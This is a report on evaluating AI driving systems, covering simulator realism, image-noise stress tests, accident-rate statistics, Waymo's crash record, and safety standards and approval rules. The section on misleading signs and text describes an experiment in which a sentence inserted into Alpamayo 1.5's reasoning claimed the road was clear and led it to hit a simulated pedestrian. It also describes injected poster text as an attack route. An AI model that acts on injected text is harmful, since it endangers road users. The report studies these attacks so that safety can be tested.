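The result cannot show whether reasoning helps, because the models also differ in training data, inputs and design. KE:SAI trained on about 1,800 hours of public driving data, including about seven hours of AlpaSim's own training scenes, which gave it practice with the simulator's images. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1 on 80,000 hours of its own recordings. In addition, most moments of most drives require only following the lane and keeping a distance. A fair test would be to train one network with and without explanations on the same data, then compare the two versions on scenes that require interpretation, such as a police officer directing traffic against the lights.

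The small model's size alone would not rule out a proof, an advantage that its score doesn't measure. It has half as many parameters as VGG16, the largest image classifier in the table of verification results above. Its attention layers and diffusion planner would still cause the difficulties described there.

### How closely a simulator matches the road

*Sim2Real-AD* (2026) divides the difference between the CARLA simulator and a real car into two gaps. The observation gap is in what the model receives, because CARLA supplies a complete and exact overhead view, which no real sensor can. The dynamics gap is in how the car moves, because the same steering command produces a different turn in a car with a different wheelbase, steering ratio, tyre grip or control delay.

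Rendering has improved most. Artists and engineers built CARLA's streets by hand, but AlpaSim and the second version of NAVSIM reconstruct real places from recorded drives and render them from new camera positions. The images get worse farther from the recorded route, so closed-loop tests are least realistic after the model has made a mistake, which is when they should be most useful.

The selection of scenes can also make a test easier than real driving. Cao and colleagues removed scenes with water droplets or flares on the lens before reconstruction, and afterwards discarded those that looked poor. Both steps make sense for producing clean images, but they leave the test without any driving with a wet lens.

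Simulated traffic can make driving look more or less dangerous than it is. If the other cars replay their recorded movements, one may hit a car that changes lanes in front of it, even though a real driver would have braked. Cao and colleagues have vehicles follow a standard formula for keeping distance, so they brake, but they are never distracted as real drivers can be. Pedestrians in their simulation still follow recorded paths and don't react. Unrealistic reactions could matter a great deal for estimating how often a car would crash, but they may matter little for ranking planners. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper on the first version, found that making background cars react barely changed the correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores.

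The choice of situations affects a score as much as the graphics do. Cao and colleagues criticise benchmarks based on nuScenes for containing too much simple driving straight ahead, which raises every system's score. Bench2Drive goes to the other extreme, concentrating on difficult situations. To turn either result into an expected rate of incidents, engineers would need to know how often each situation occurs in the operational design domain. *DriveE2E* (2025) moves closer to real conditions by rebuilding real junctions in CARLA and using traffic recorded at those junctions.

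The scoring software needs testing too. According to NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), following the human driver's recorded path could count as a violation in some early scenes. Later, the organisers discovered that their software had not checked whether cars left the road on one of the competition's two tracks. In October they corrected false failures and rescored all existing entries. They found these faults because the competition is public and the teams report problems. A company's private simulator may contain similar faults, with fewer outsiders looking for them.

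Engineers can measure how closely a simulator matches real driving by repeating the same manoeuvre in the simulator and on a test track and comparing the paths, or by feeding the model real and rendered images of the same moment and comparing its plans. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, also cites intermediate methods, in which the car's real computer or a whole real car operates in simulated traffic.

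The correlations above compare NAVSIM with Bench2Drive or nuPlan, which are both simulators, and not with driving on real roads. Even a perfect correlation with real driving would not be enough to support a safety claim. If every system crashed ten times as often on the road as in the simulator, the correlation would be 1, but the simulated crash rates would be too low by a factor of ten.

### Disturbing the camera images

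Stress tests keep the recorded scene and make it harder to see. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) ran the first Alpamayo model, R1, on 1,996 recorded clips. They repeated each clip under eight disturbances (four strengths of random pixel noise, darker images, brighter images and two densities of artificial fog), for 15,968 disturbed runs. The noise strength σ is the standard deviation of the random amount added to each pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, as is usual, σ = 70 shifts about a third of the values by more than 70 levels.

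They counted a noise level as tolerable if it raised the average displacement error by less than 15%. For each type of scene, they also measured how often a disturbance led to a severe deviation, using only the runs in which the disturbance had changed the model's written explanation. They sorted those runs into six bands by how far the new path departed from the undisturbed one, and counted the top two bands as severe.

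| Scene type | Clips | Highest tolerable noise (95% interval) | Severe share of runs with a changed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 213 | 50 (10 to 70) | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 (30 to 70) | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 (30 to 70) | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 (50 to 70) | 6.8% |
| Intersection | 344 | 70 (50 to 70) | 8.8% |
| Stop signal | 302 | 70 (50 to 70) | 11.8% |

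The model tolerated more noise when responding to stop signals than when keeping its lane, but the share of severe deviations was about four times as high for stop signals. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that the model rarely misses a traffic light or stop sign because it stands out even in a noisy image, but that when the model does miss one, it may drive on and end up far from where it should have stopped. Lane keeping depends on faint markings, and errors there begin at lower noise levels but stay small. If this explanation is right, a single noise limit for the whole system would hide which scenes have the worst failures.

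The evidence for the severe deviations is stronger than that for the noise limits. The percentages correspond to about 71 severe runs for stop signals and 13 for lane keeping. The ratio stays close to four if runs with unchanged explanations are included, as long as few of those were severe. But the interval for the lane-keeping noise limit covers every noise level tested, so the true limit could equal that for stop signals. For stop signals, σ = 70 passed in only 56% of the repeated samples that the researchers drew from their clips.

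The 15% budget also allows a larger increase in error in scenes where the model was less accurate to begin with. Its error on undisturbed images was 2.47 metres for stop signals and 1.31 metres for lane keeping, so the budget allows an extra 37 centimetres for stop signals and 20 for lane keeping. Over all the classified clips, the average error at σ = 70 was 2.214 metres, half a centimetre above the 2.209 allowed, so the overall limit is σ = 50 rather than 70.

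Neither measure counts collisions. A path that strays half a metre into oncoming traffic is a small deviation, and a needless stop on an empty road can be a large one. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge this and call their severe bands a proxy. They also list disturbances they did not test, including missing frames and delayed images. Both work for NVIDIA, which makes the model. The model and clips are public but the detailed logs are not, so others can repeat the experiment without being able to check the original logs.

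In an earlier study of the same runs, *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that the explanation changed in 34% of them. In those runs, the path moved 5.3 times as far on average as in the others. The amount of rewording, from one word to a completely new sentence, made no difference to how far the path moved. A monitor in a car could not use this signal directly, because it would have no clear image of the foggy road for comparison. Random sampling may account for some of the changed explanations, because the researchers compared each disturbed run with only one clean run.

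### Answers that ignore the image

DriveBench tests how vision-language models answer questions when their input is disturbed. It covered 12 models and 17 input conditions. According to Priyadershi and Frtunikj, it found that the models relied on habits learned from text when the images got worse. For example, a model asked what to do at a junction can reply that the car should slow down and watch for pedestrians. This is good advice at almost any junction, so the model could give it without using the camera images.

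A model that barely uses the image can look robust. If fog hardly lowers its score, the model may perceive the scene well in fog, or it may have relied little on the image even in clear weather. The same ambiguity affects the Alpamayo study, where 66% of explanations did not change under the disturbance. Testers can distinguish the two cases by removing the image or replacing it with one that calls for a different answer. If the model's answer stays the same, the question does not test vision.

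Later work that tested driving rather than question answering has found related shortcuts. In KE:SAI's *Talks*, Andreas Geiger presents Fail2Drive, a set of 100 paired CARLA routes that includes 30 objects absent from the models' training data. Leading systems did much worse on the new versions, including SimLingo, the VLA with a Bench2Drive score of 86. Some systems had memorised manoeuvres for avoiding familiar obstacles and ignored unfamiliar ones. Fail2Drive tests different models on a different task, so it does not replicate DriveBench, but it supports the same suspicion that good scores can come from shortcuts.

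### Misleading signs and text

A scene can also mislead a model even when every image is sharp. A lorry may carry a picture of a stop sign, or someone may alter a real sign on purpose. VLAs are also vulnerable to text because they can read, and words on a poster enter the same network that processes the passenger's instructions. In their survey of VLA safety, Li and colleagues identify the image encoder as the main entry point for manipulated pictures.

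Most measured failures in driving concern the parts that recognise objects. Priyadershi and Frtunikj cite work in which image classifiers misjudged physically altered objects, and slight noise changed the outputs of the traffic-sign networks in the verification contest. A misread sign does not necessarily cause a wrong trajectory, since the car may also have a map with the speed limit. A newer benchmark, RoboDriveVLM, scores the resulting trajectories in 64,559 cases, with six kinds of sensor disturbance and five kinds of altered prompt.

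The clearest evidence linking false text to a collision comes from an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, in which Alpamayo 1.5 hit a simulated pedestrian after the researchers inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the road was clear. The experiment does not show whether a roadside sign could have the same effect, because the model would first have to read the sign and treat it as relevant.

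Defences against misleading input include training on manipulated examples, guardrails on the model's decisions, and runtime monitors. Li and colleagues list defences that work against physical objects and guarantees for whole trajectories among the open problems. A model can also be taught to refuse dangerous instructions. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) argues that SimLingo is safe partly because it can reject instructions such as an order to reverse towards a pedestrian. The argument is explicitly set in the CARLA simulator. It concerns instructions from users, so it does not establish how SimLingo would respond to an instruction printed on a sign.

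### What a score lacks as safety evidence

A safety argument needs an estimate of harm, and benchmark scores are a poor substitute for one. Bench2Drive applies the same penalty for hitting a pedestrian at walking pace as at 50 km/h, and NAVSIM's collision term does not depend on impact speed either. A developer could add a model of injury risk to a simulator, but would then have to show that the simulated impact speeds are realistic.

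The benchmarks' coverage is also limited. According to NVIDIA, AlpaSim's public scenes last about 20 seconds each, so the 913 scenes behind Alpamayo 2 Super's score amount to about five hours of driving. The challenge's private scenes provide much better coverage, with thousands of scenes from ten countries, but a robotaxi company would still have to show that they include the conditions in its own operational design domain, such as level crossings or heavy rain at night. KE:SAI adds that an improvement in the average can hide a weakness in one skill.

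Private scenes also help make the test partly independent of the training data. NVIDIA's AlpaGym lets developers train a model by trial and error inside AlpaSim. A model trained that way can learn the simulated drivers' behavior and the rendered images' appearance, and both will be the same in the private scenes. A stricter test would use a different simulator, or recordings from a fleet that supplied none of the training data.

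Most leaderboards give a score without a confidence bound, and the bound would often show that true performance could be much worse than the score. Suppose a model drove all 913 scenes without a collision, and the scenes were a random sample of real driving. At 95% confidence, its true rate could still be as high as one collision in about 300 scenes, or one every hour and three-quarters of driving.

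## Estimating accident rates from road miles

The limit of one collision in 300 scenes, after 913 clean ones, comes from a short calculation that works equally well for road miles. Suppose crashes happen independently, at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance of driving *m* miles without one is then e^(−λm). The 95% bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λm) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/*m*, or about 3/*m*

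A fleet with a million clean miles can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above about three crashes per million miles.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied this reasoning to road deaths. At the human rate they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet must drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as American drivers. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, estimates a rate of 1.10 for 2025, which lowers the requirement to 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. If that rate held all year, the requirement would be 303 million miles.

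A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test. It would average 1.5 deaths over 272 million miles, which gives it only a 22% chance of recording none. The required distance rises to 431 million miles after one death and 572 million after two.

Proving a 20% improvement takes far longer. Over a distance in which human drivers would cause *N* deaths, a fleet that is 20% safer would cause 0.8*N* on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.8*N*). For 95% confidence, the gap of 0.2*N* has to be at least 1.645 standard deviations, which requires *N* ≈ 54, or 4.9 billion miles. Even then, the fleet has only about a 50% chance of passing, because it will do worse than its average about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 11 billion miles.

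Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release, because the fleets of 2016 would have needed tens or hundreds of years to drive enough miles. Commercial service now accumulates miles much faster. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo (2026) gave a total of just over 220 million for the end of March, so about 50 million of those miles came in the last three months. At that pace, driving 4.9 billion miles would still take about 25 years.

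### Clean runs in simulation

For simulated runs, the chance of *n* clean results is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance of failure in each run. After 30 clean runs, *p* could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence. SanDRA had no collisions in 30 runs in dense four-lane traffic, but these were three repeats of each of ten starting situations. If repeats of a situation always end the same way, only ten of the results are independent, and the bound rises to about 26%. The right figure is between the two and depends on how much the repeats differ. Running the same ten situations a thousand times would not help much.

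Showing in simulation that a self-driving car matches human drivers on serious injuries would take about 100 million scenes. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so the car would have to drive about 14 million miles without one. A 20-second scene at 25 mph covers 0.14 miles. The scenes would have to be drawn at random from ordinary driving, and the simulator would have to reproduce real crashes at the right rate.

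### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo publishes how many fewer crashes, regardless of fault, its cars had than human drivers would have had over the same distance, both as a number and as a percentage. The approximate counts below are calculated from those two figures. The intervals are calculated as if the human crash rate were known exactly, so they cover only chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes.

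| Outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85 to 99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77 to 85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79 to 85%) |

The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. They had 7 with pedestrians instead of 93, and 9 with cyclists instead of 65. Front-to-rear crashes showed the smallest reduction, from an expected 169 to 88, and make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

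Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta, but the evidence is much stronger for Los Angeles. Its cars drove 67 million miles there, in which human drivers would have had about ten serious crashes. The zero-event bound is 0.04 per million miles, well under the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta its cars drove 8.6 million miles, in which human drivers would have had about two. A fleet with the human crash rate would have had a 15% chance of recording none, and the bound of 0.35 is above the human rate of 0.22.

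Waymo includes fatal crashes in its "serious injury or worse" category and does not report them separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result.

### The human baseline

Waymo's estimated reduction in crashes depends heavily on which human drivers its cars are compared with. Waymo uses police-reported crashes in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury-crash rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report. Without this adjustment, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

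The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read accounts of 975 incidents involving driverless or supervised test cars from several companies between July 2021 and December 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors. By this standard, driverless Waymo cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. Their rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06, with a 95% interval of 60 to 75%.

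The two analyses differ most in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 across the whole urban area. The adjustment for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest probably comes from Waymo's weighting towards dense city streets. Weighting is fairer in principle, since a car in the city centre faces more risk than one in a suburb, but it makes the result depend on a model of where crashes happen. Even with the baseline less favourable to Waymo, IIHS found that its cars' crash rates in San Francisco were lower than those of human drivers, by 35% for police-reportable crashes of all kinds and 76% for injury crashes.

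In the IIHS data, other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven ones. The interval runs from 65% less to 3% more, so the improvement is uncertain, but there is no sign of the large increase in rear-end collisions that needless braking by cautious driving software might cause.

The study found no fatal Waymo crashes. On the same streets, human drivers had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in about 222 billion miles. A fleet with the human rate would average 1.1 involvements in 50 million miles and have none about a third of the time. The absence of fatal Waymo crashes is therefore very little evidence that Waymo's fatal crash rate is lower than the human rate.

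### Objections and replies

A Waymo driving to its next passenger has no occupants who could be injured. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), an analysis of federal reports from all operators of automated cars, 28% of the more severe driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of similar human crashes. Among occupied driverless cars the share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its figures include people outside the car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. This reply is mostly convincing. In the IIHS data, the Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes. If those crashes had caused injuries as often as crashes of occupied cars, Waymo's injury rate would be about 65% below the human rate instead of 75%, counting injuries of unknown severity for both Waymo and human drivers.

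A harder objection is that the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating it does not by itself make a car safe, as Teoh and colleagues point out. Waymo answers that it wants to measure the effect on today's roads, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Its partial answer is a comparison with newer cars. In a study of insurance claims with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models and 92% fewer than all human drivers.

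Operators also write the crash reports. Jang used a language model to extract facts from the written accounts, and it identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the coded damage data showed the automated car hitting the other vehicle. The wording had apparently made it look as if the automated car had been hit. Waymo's injury totals depend less on wording because they come mainly from coded fields. The company also publishes the report numbers so that others can check which crashes it included.

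Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police data leave out such crashes for human drivers too. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. If nothing touched the Waymo, Waymo would not count this crash. The rule is the same for both groups, but it would make robotaxis look safer than they are if they stop or hesitate more often than human drivers in ways that lead others to crash.

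Comparable rates are mostly unavailable for other companies. Federal rules require them to report crashes but not miles, and *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) explains that a crash count without miles mixes a system's behaviour with the size of its fleet. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo, and they want regulators to require mileage reports. Jang instead compares the mix of crash types, which needs no mileage. The share of crashes involving a turn across another vehicle's path was less than half as large for self-driving cars as for human drivers, but a fleet with that mix could still crash more often than people do.

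IIHS president David Harkey says in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that these cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The evidence supports that for Waymo in the cities it has served, though how much safer the cars are is less certain.

### How much credit the language model deserves

Waymo's crash figures pool all driverless miles to date across software versions, so nobody can use them to compare miles driven with and without the slower vision-language model that advises its driving system. The independent IIHS result uses data only through the end of 2024, a year before Waymo described that design.

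Even a complete record of versions would not show how much the language model reduced crashes, because crash rates measure the whole car and remote staff may reduce them too. Waymo says that its cars can ask a person for information in "challenging or uncommon situations", and that this is part of why it has been able to expand safely. Developers add language models for the same situations, so a good outcome in one of them could be due to either the model or the person.

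Suppose the model's mistakes cause 2% of Waymo's injury crashes, and a new version makes three times as many mistakes. The overall injury crash rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.70 per million miles. The fleet would have to drive about 2.5 billion miles for a 50% chance of detecting the change.

Engineers could learn more by replaying recorded scenes with and without the model's advice and examining every case in which the path changes. However, the decoder learned to drive with the advice and may not have been trained to drive without it, so some of the changes could result from that lack of training.

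### Miles from an older version

After a model update, a Bayesian estimate makes explicit how much the old version's miles still count. It starts with a prior, which is a range of plausible crash rates weighted by how likely each one seems, and updates it with new data.

Take Waymo's three serious crashes in 271 million miles, and imagine that a new version then drives 10 million miles without one. Give each old mile a weight *w* between 0 and 1. With a prior that initially favours no rate over another, the updated rate follows a gamma distribution with shape 1 + 3*w* and exposure 271*w* + 10 million miles. The 95% upper bounds are:

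| Weight of old miles | Upper bound per million miles |
|---|---|
| 1 (nothing relevant changed) | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0 (a new driver) | 0.30 |

The human benchmark is 0.21, so the new version is clearly better than human drivers if the previous version's miles count for even a tenth, and unproven if they count for nothing. The weight *w* cannot be estimated from the crash data. It has to come from evidence about the change itself, such as how often the two versions plan different paths in the same scenes. A small bug fix might justify a weight near 1. It is much harder to choose a weight for a new language model, which has different parameters throughout and unknown new mistakes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) addresses a related problem that insurers face when a fleet moves to new roads or weather.

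Waymo says it pools its versions because smaller groups give less statistical power, and it relies on separate tests to approve each release. It is right about statistical power. At the old rate, the expected number of serious crashes in 50 million miles is about 0.6. A version three times as dangerous would still have a 19% chance of driving that far without a serious crash.

### Learning more from fewer miles

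A short test is enough to show that a driving system is unsafe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a track in Michigan. They estimated three crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Showing that a system is safe takes much longer, and every method for shortening the test relies on an assumption in place of some of the miles.

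*How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016), a reply to the RAND study, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, because crashes are more common and counting them would need only about a million miles. This assumes that crashes of automated cars are fatal about as often as those of human drivers, since the cars still have seat belts and airbags. Waymo's record shows that such ratios can change. Its cars had serious injuries in under 2% of their injury crashes, compared with about 6% in the human benchmark. This difference favours Waymo, but a system that rarely had minor crashes and occasionally ran a red light at speed would look safer than it is if judged by its crash count.

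Near misses are even more common. Engineers can count moments when the time to collision falls below a threshold, or measure the post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. These measures can be used to estimate crash rates if near misses turn into crashes at a stable, known rate. That rate may not hold when a language model misinterprets what it sees, because a car that misreads a closed-road sign can drive for some time without a near miss.

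Extreme-value theory tries to calculate the link. Engineers take the closest encounter from each block of driving, fit a standard curve to those values and extend it to zero seconds, which is a crash. Suppose the closest encounter in each 1,000 miles is typically two seconds. In the simplest version of the curve, the chance of a crash per block is:

1 − exp(−e^(−2/*σ*))

Here *σ* measures, in seconds, how widely the closest encounters vary. With *σ* = 0.2 the result is one crash in 22 million miles, and with *σ* = 0.25 it is one in 3 million, so a modest error in fitting the curve changes the answer sevenfold. The method also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of ordinary close encounters, but a crash that happens because the model never detected the cyclist may have no milder version in the data.

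Importance sampling simulates dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road, then weights the results to correct for the difference. Suppose a sharp cut-in happens in one scene out of 10,000, and the car crashes in 1% of cut-ins. With ordinary sampling, engineers would need 3 million scenes to see three crashes. If half of the simulated scenes are cut-ins, they need 600. They then count each crash as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a crash, so three crashes in 600 scenes give the correct rate of one per million scenes.

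The correction requires the true frequency of each situation. If engineers assume that cut-ins happen in one scene out of 10,000 but the true frequency is one in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low. The estimate also leaves out the risk from any situation that nobody included, though it can still look precise. Engineers can use recorded traffic to measure how often cut-ins happen. But they may have no list of situations to sample from for the scenes that are the reason for using a language model, such as an officer's improvised gestures.

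### Provable probabilistic safety

He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, propose combining proofs with such statistics. They give up on proving that a car or robot never fails, and aim to prove that its average failure rate is below a threshold *θ*. Formal methods would cover a set of situations in which failure is provably impossible. For everything else, the proof has to show that:

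failure rate in the samples + sampling error + vehicle error + environment error < *θ*

Sampling error comes from running a limited number of simulations. Vehicle error comes from differences between the simulated car and the real one, and environment error comes from differences between the simulated surroundings and the real ones.

The verified set can greatly reduce the amount of sampling needed. If *θ* is one failure in a million situations, plain sampling requires about 3 million results without a failure. If proofs cover 99% of situations, engineers only have to sample the remaining 1%, where the permitted failure rate is 100 times higher, so 30,000 results without a failure are enough. But this calculation leaves no allowance for the other two errors, and the proofs have to cover the car's perception, which the motion checks described earlier do not.

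The two simulation errors are the main obstacle. With *θ* at one in a million, they must together add less than one failure per million situations. Confirming this directly requires observing about as many real driving situations as measuring the failure rate on the road would. He and colleagues suggest statistical techniques for estimating how far simulated and real situations differ, and acknowledge that bounding these errors is hard. Their paper is a roadmap and does not include a proof for an actual car. Today it is most clearly useful for checking other people's claims. A company that reports a simulated crash rate without a figure for either simulation error has not bounded the rate on the road.

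The threshold is also a social choice. In a survey cited by He and colleagues, half of the respondents would accept a crash rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population". If that means deaths per person per year, it is about 200 times lower than the current American rate. Because the rate is an average, a fleet could meet it while remaining much more dangerous than average at level crossings or for people in wheelchairs.

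## Safety standards, approval and the safety case

A company launching a new driving system has no crash record for it, so it has to justify the launch with other evidence. Engineering standards describe how to gather and organise that evidence. Approval rules determine who examines the evidence before the car drives in traffic. In the United States, that can be the manufacturer alone.

### Faults and integrity levels

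ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, covers hazards that arise when a car's electronics or software malfunction. Engineers start with a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), in which they list the ways the car could malfunction and rate each one on three scales, which Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening, survival uncertain), exposure from E1 (a very unlikely situation) to E4 (a likely one), and controllability from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (hard or impossible to control).

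Unless severity or controllability is zero, the integrity level depends only on the sum of the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives level D, the strictest; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is labelled QM (quality management), which means ordinary quality control is enough.

Suppose a language model can order a lane change into an occupied motorway lane. The result could be fatal (S3) and the situation is common (E4). If an attentive driver can normally correct the mistake (C2), the three ratings add up to 9. In a robotaxi, nobody can correct it (C3), so the sum is 10 and level D applies.

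Level D of ISO 26262 requires engineers to trace every safety requirement to code and tests, which they cannot do for a large driving network. The standard allows them to assign level D to an independent component instead, such as a filter that checks each manoeuvre, and leave the model at QM (ordinary quality management), as long as no failure of the model can disable the filter.

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm warn that some people take a QM rating to mean that a component cannot cause harm, and then leave it out of further analysis. People could easily make this mistake with a language model behind a filter.

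### Hazards without a fault

One example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Suppose the perception software mistakes an ordinary road beside a motorway for the motorway. The car offers to steer, the driver accepts, and a wrongly computed path takes the car out of its lane and into another vehicle. The hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) rates this S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. These add up to 6, so the feature is classed as QM (quality management). The rating is this low because the driver is responsible for checking that the road is suitable.

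No part has broken in this example, so it falls under ISO 21448, the 2022 standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). If severity and controllability are both rated above zero, the team must assess the remaining risk against an acceptance criterion, even if exposure is rated low. The criterion may start as a principle, such as that the system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver, but the team must then turn it into measurable targets.

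Abbaspour and colleagues give one undesired event per million kilometres as an example of a target. Their illustrative requirements for the software that recognises the right kind of road include an accuracy of at least 99% and no more than one false classification in ten hours. The software computes a confidence score at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. If every score counts as a classification, the second requirement is much stricter, because 99% accuracy allows 1,800 errors in ten hours.

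Meeting even the stricter requirement is not enough to reach the target. At 100 km/h, one error in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so the team must also measure whether at most one in 1,000 of these errors leads to an undesired event.

A SOTIF analysis also depends on finding the conditions that trigger a failure. For a camera, engineers can list low sun, spray and dirt on the lens, and test each one. With a language model, passengers' instructions and text on posters can also trigger failures, and no team can list all of these. Feakins and colleagues treat delay as a SOTIF problem too, because a model that takes ten seconds to answer may be working as designed.

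### Standards for AI and for automated cars

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to components that contain AI. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, may later become a full standard.) The development team derives safety requirements for the AI component and links each one to requirements for the training data, so that the links can be traced in either direction. A carmaker that licenses a general-purpose model cannot make these links without access to the training data.

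ISO/PAS 8800 addresses the particular problems of language models most closely in a few short sections on value alignment, which it defines as AI behaviour that fits human values and the system's intended purpose. Feakins and colleagues list the methods it suggests, including adversarial testing, an ethical framework and "value specification". For a language model, value specification usually means a system prompt, an instruction that the developer places before every input. They cite critics who compare this to a fox guarding the henhouse, because the safeguard works only if the model follows it.

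ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on designing and testing whole automated vehicles at Levels 3 and 4. At Level 3 the car drives itself but may ask a person to take over. UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Both are broad enough to cover a car with a language model, but the company must work out what evidence such a model needs.

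None of these standards requires a mathematical proof about the network. A company may offer one as evidence, which would be sensible for a small collision checker. If the standards required such a proof for the driving model, no current VLA could comply.

### Approval in December 2026

| Place | State of the rules | Who decides | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Draft, open to objections until the end of January 2027 | National approval authority | Safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service |
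| European Union | In force since 2022 for fully automated vehicles | National approval authority | Safety management, coverage of relevant traffic scenarios, test results and reports from use |
| China | GB 44721-2026, issued in July 2026, applies from July 2027 | Government | A safety case and detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4 |
| Britain | Act passed in 2024, scheme not yet fully in force | Government | Safe and lawful driving without human control |
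| United States | In force | Manufacturer, subject to later investigation | Compliance with equipment standards |

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). It produced two texts because countries certify cars in different ways. Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve each type of vehicle and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. No. 26 takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

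Regulation No. 185 is not yet law. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object, and the regulation will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

Both texts require the manufacturer to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer presents the evidence in a safety case, which the authority may review. Session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) confirm that the drafters relied more on the safety case, the company's safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

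The rules do not specify how well a competent and careful driver drives. Under a proposal for the accompanying guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs in May 2026, each manufacturer would explain how it determines and applies that standard. Two companies could then pass with different benchmarks. The choice of benchmark matters a great deal, as the disagreement over San Francisco's human crash rate showed.

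The UN rules don't single out language models either. Siddartha Khastgir, who heads research on safe autonomy at Warwick, calls them technology neutral in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). A VLA therefore has to meet the same requirements as a conventional planner. This keeps the rules from going out of date, but it leaves approval authorities without specific questions to ask about prompts, stated reasoning or distilled models. The UN's experts may add some. The agenda for their meeting on 7 to 11 December, published by GlobalAutoRegs, includes end-to-end systems and SOTIF assessments.

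The rules also start at Level 3, so "Level 2+" cars such as the Mercedes CLA fall under separate rules for driver assistance.

The EU already has its own approval procedure, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), whose latest consolidated text dates from March 2026. Its introduction calls for criteria to judge a manufacturer's test results, "in particular validation results from virtual toolchains". The authority's job therefore includes judging how realistic the simulator is, which matters for any VLA tested mostly in simulation.

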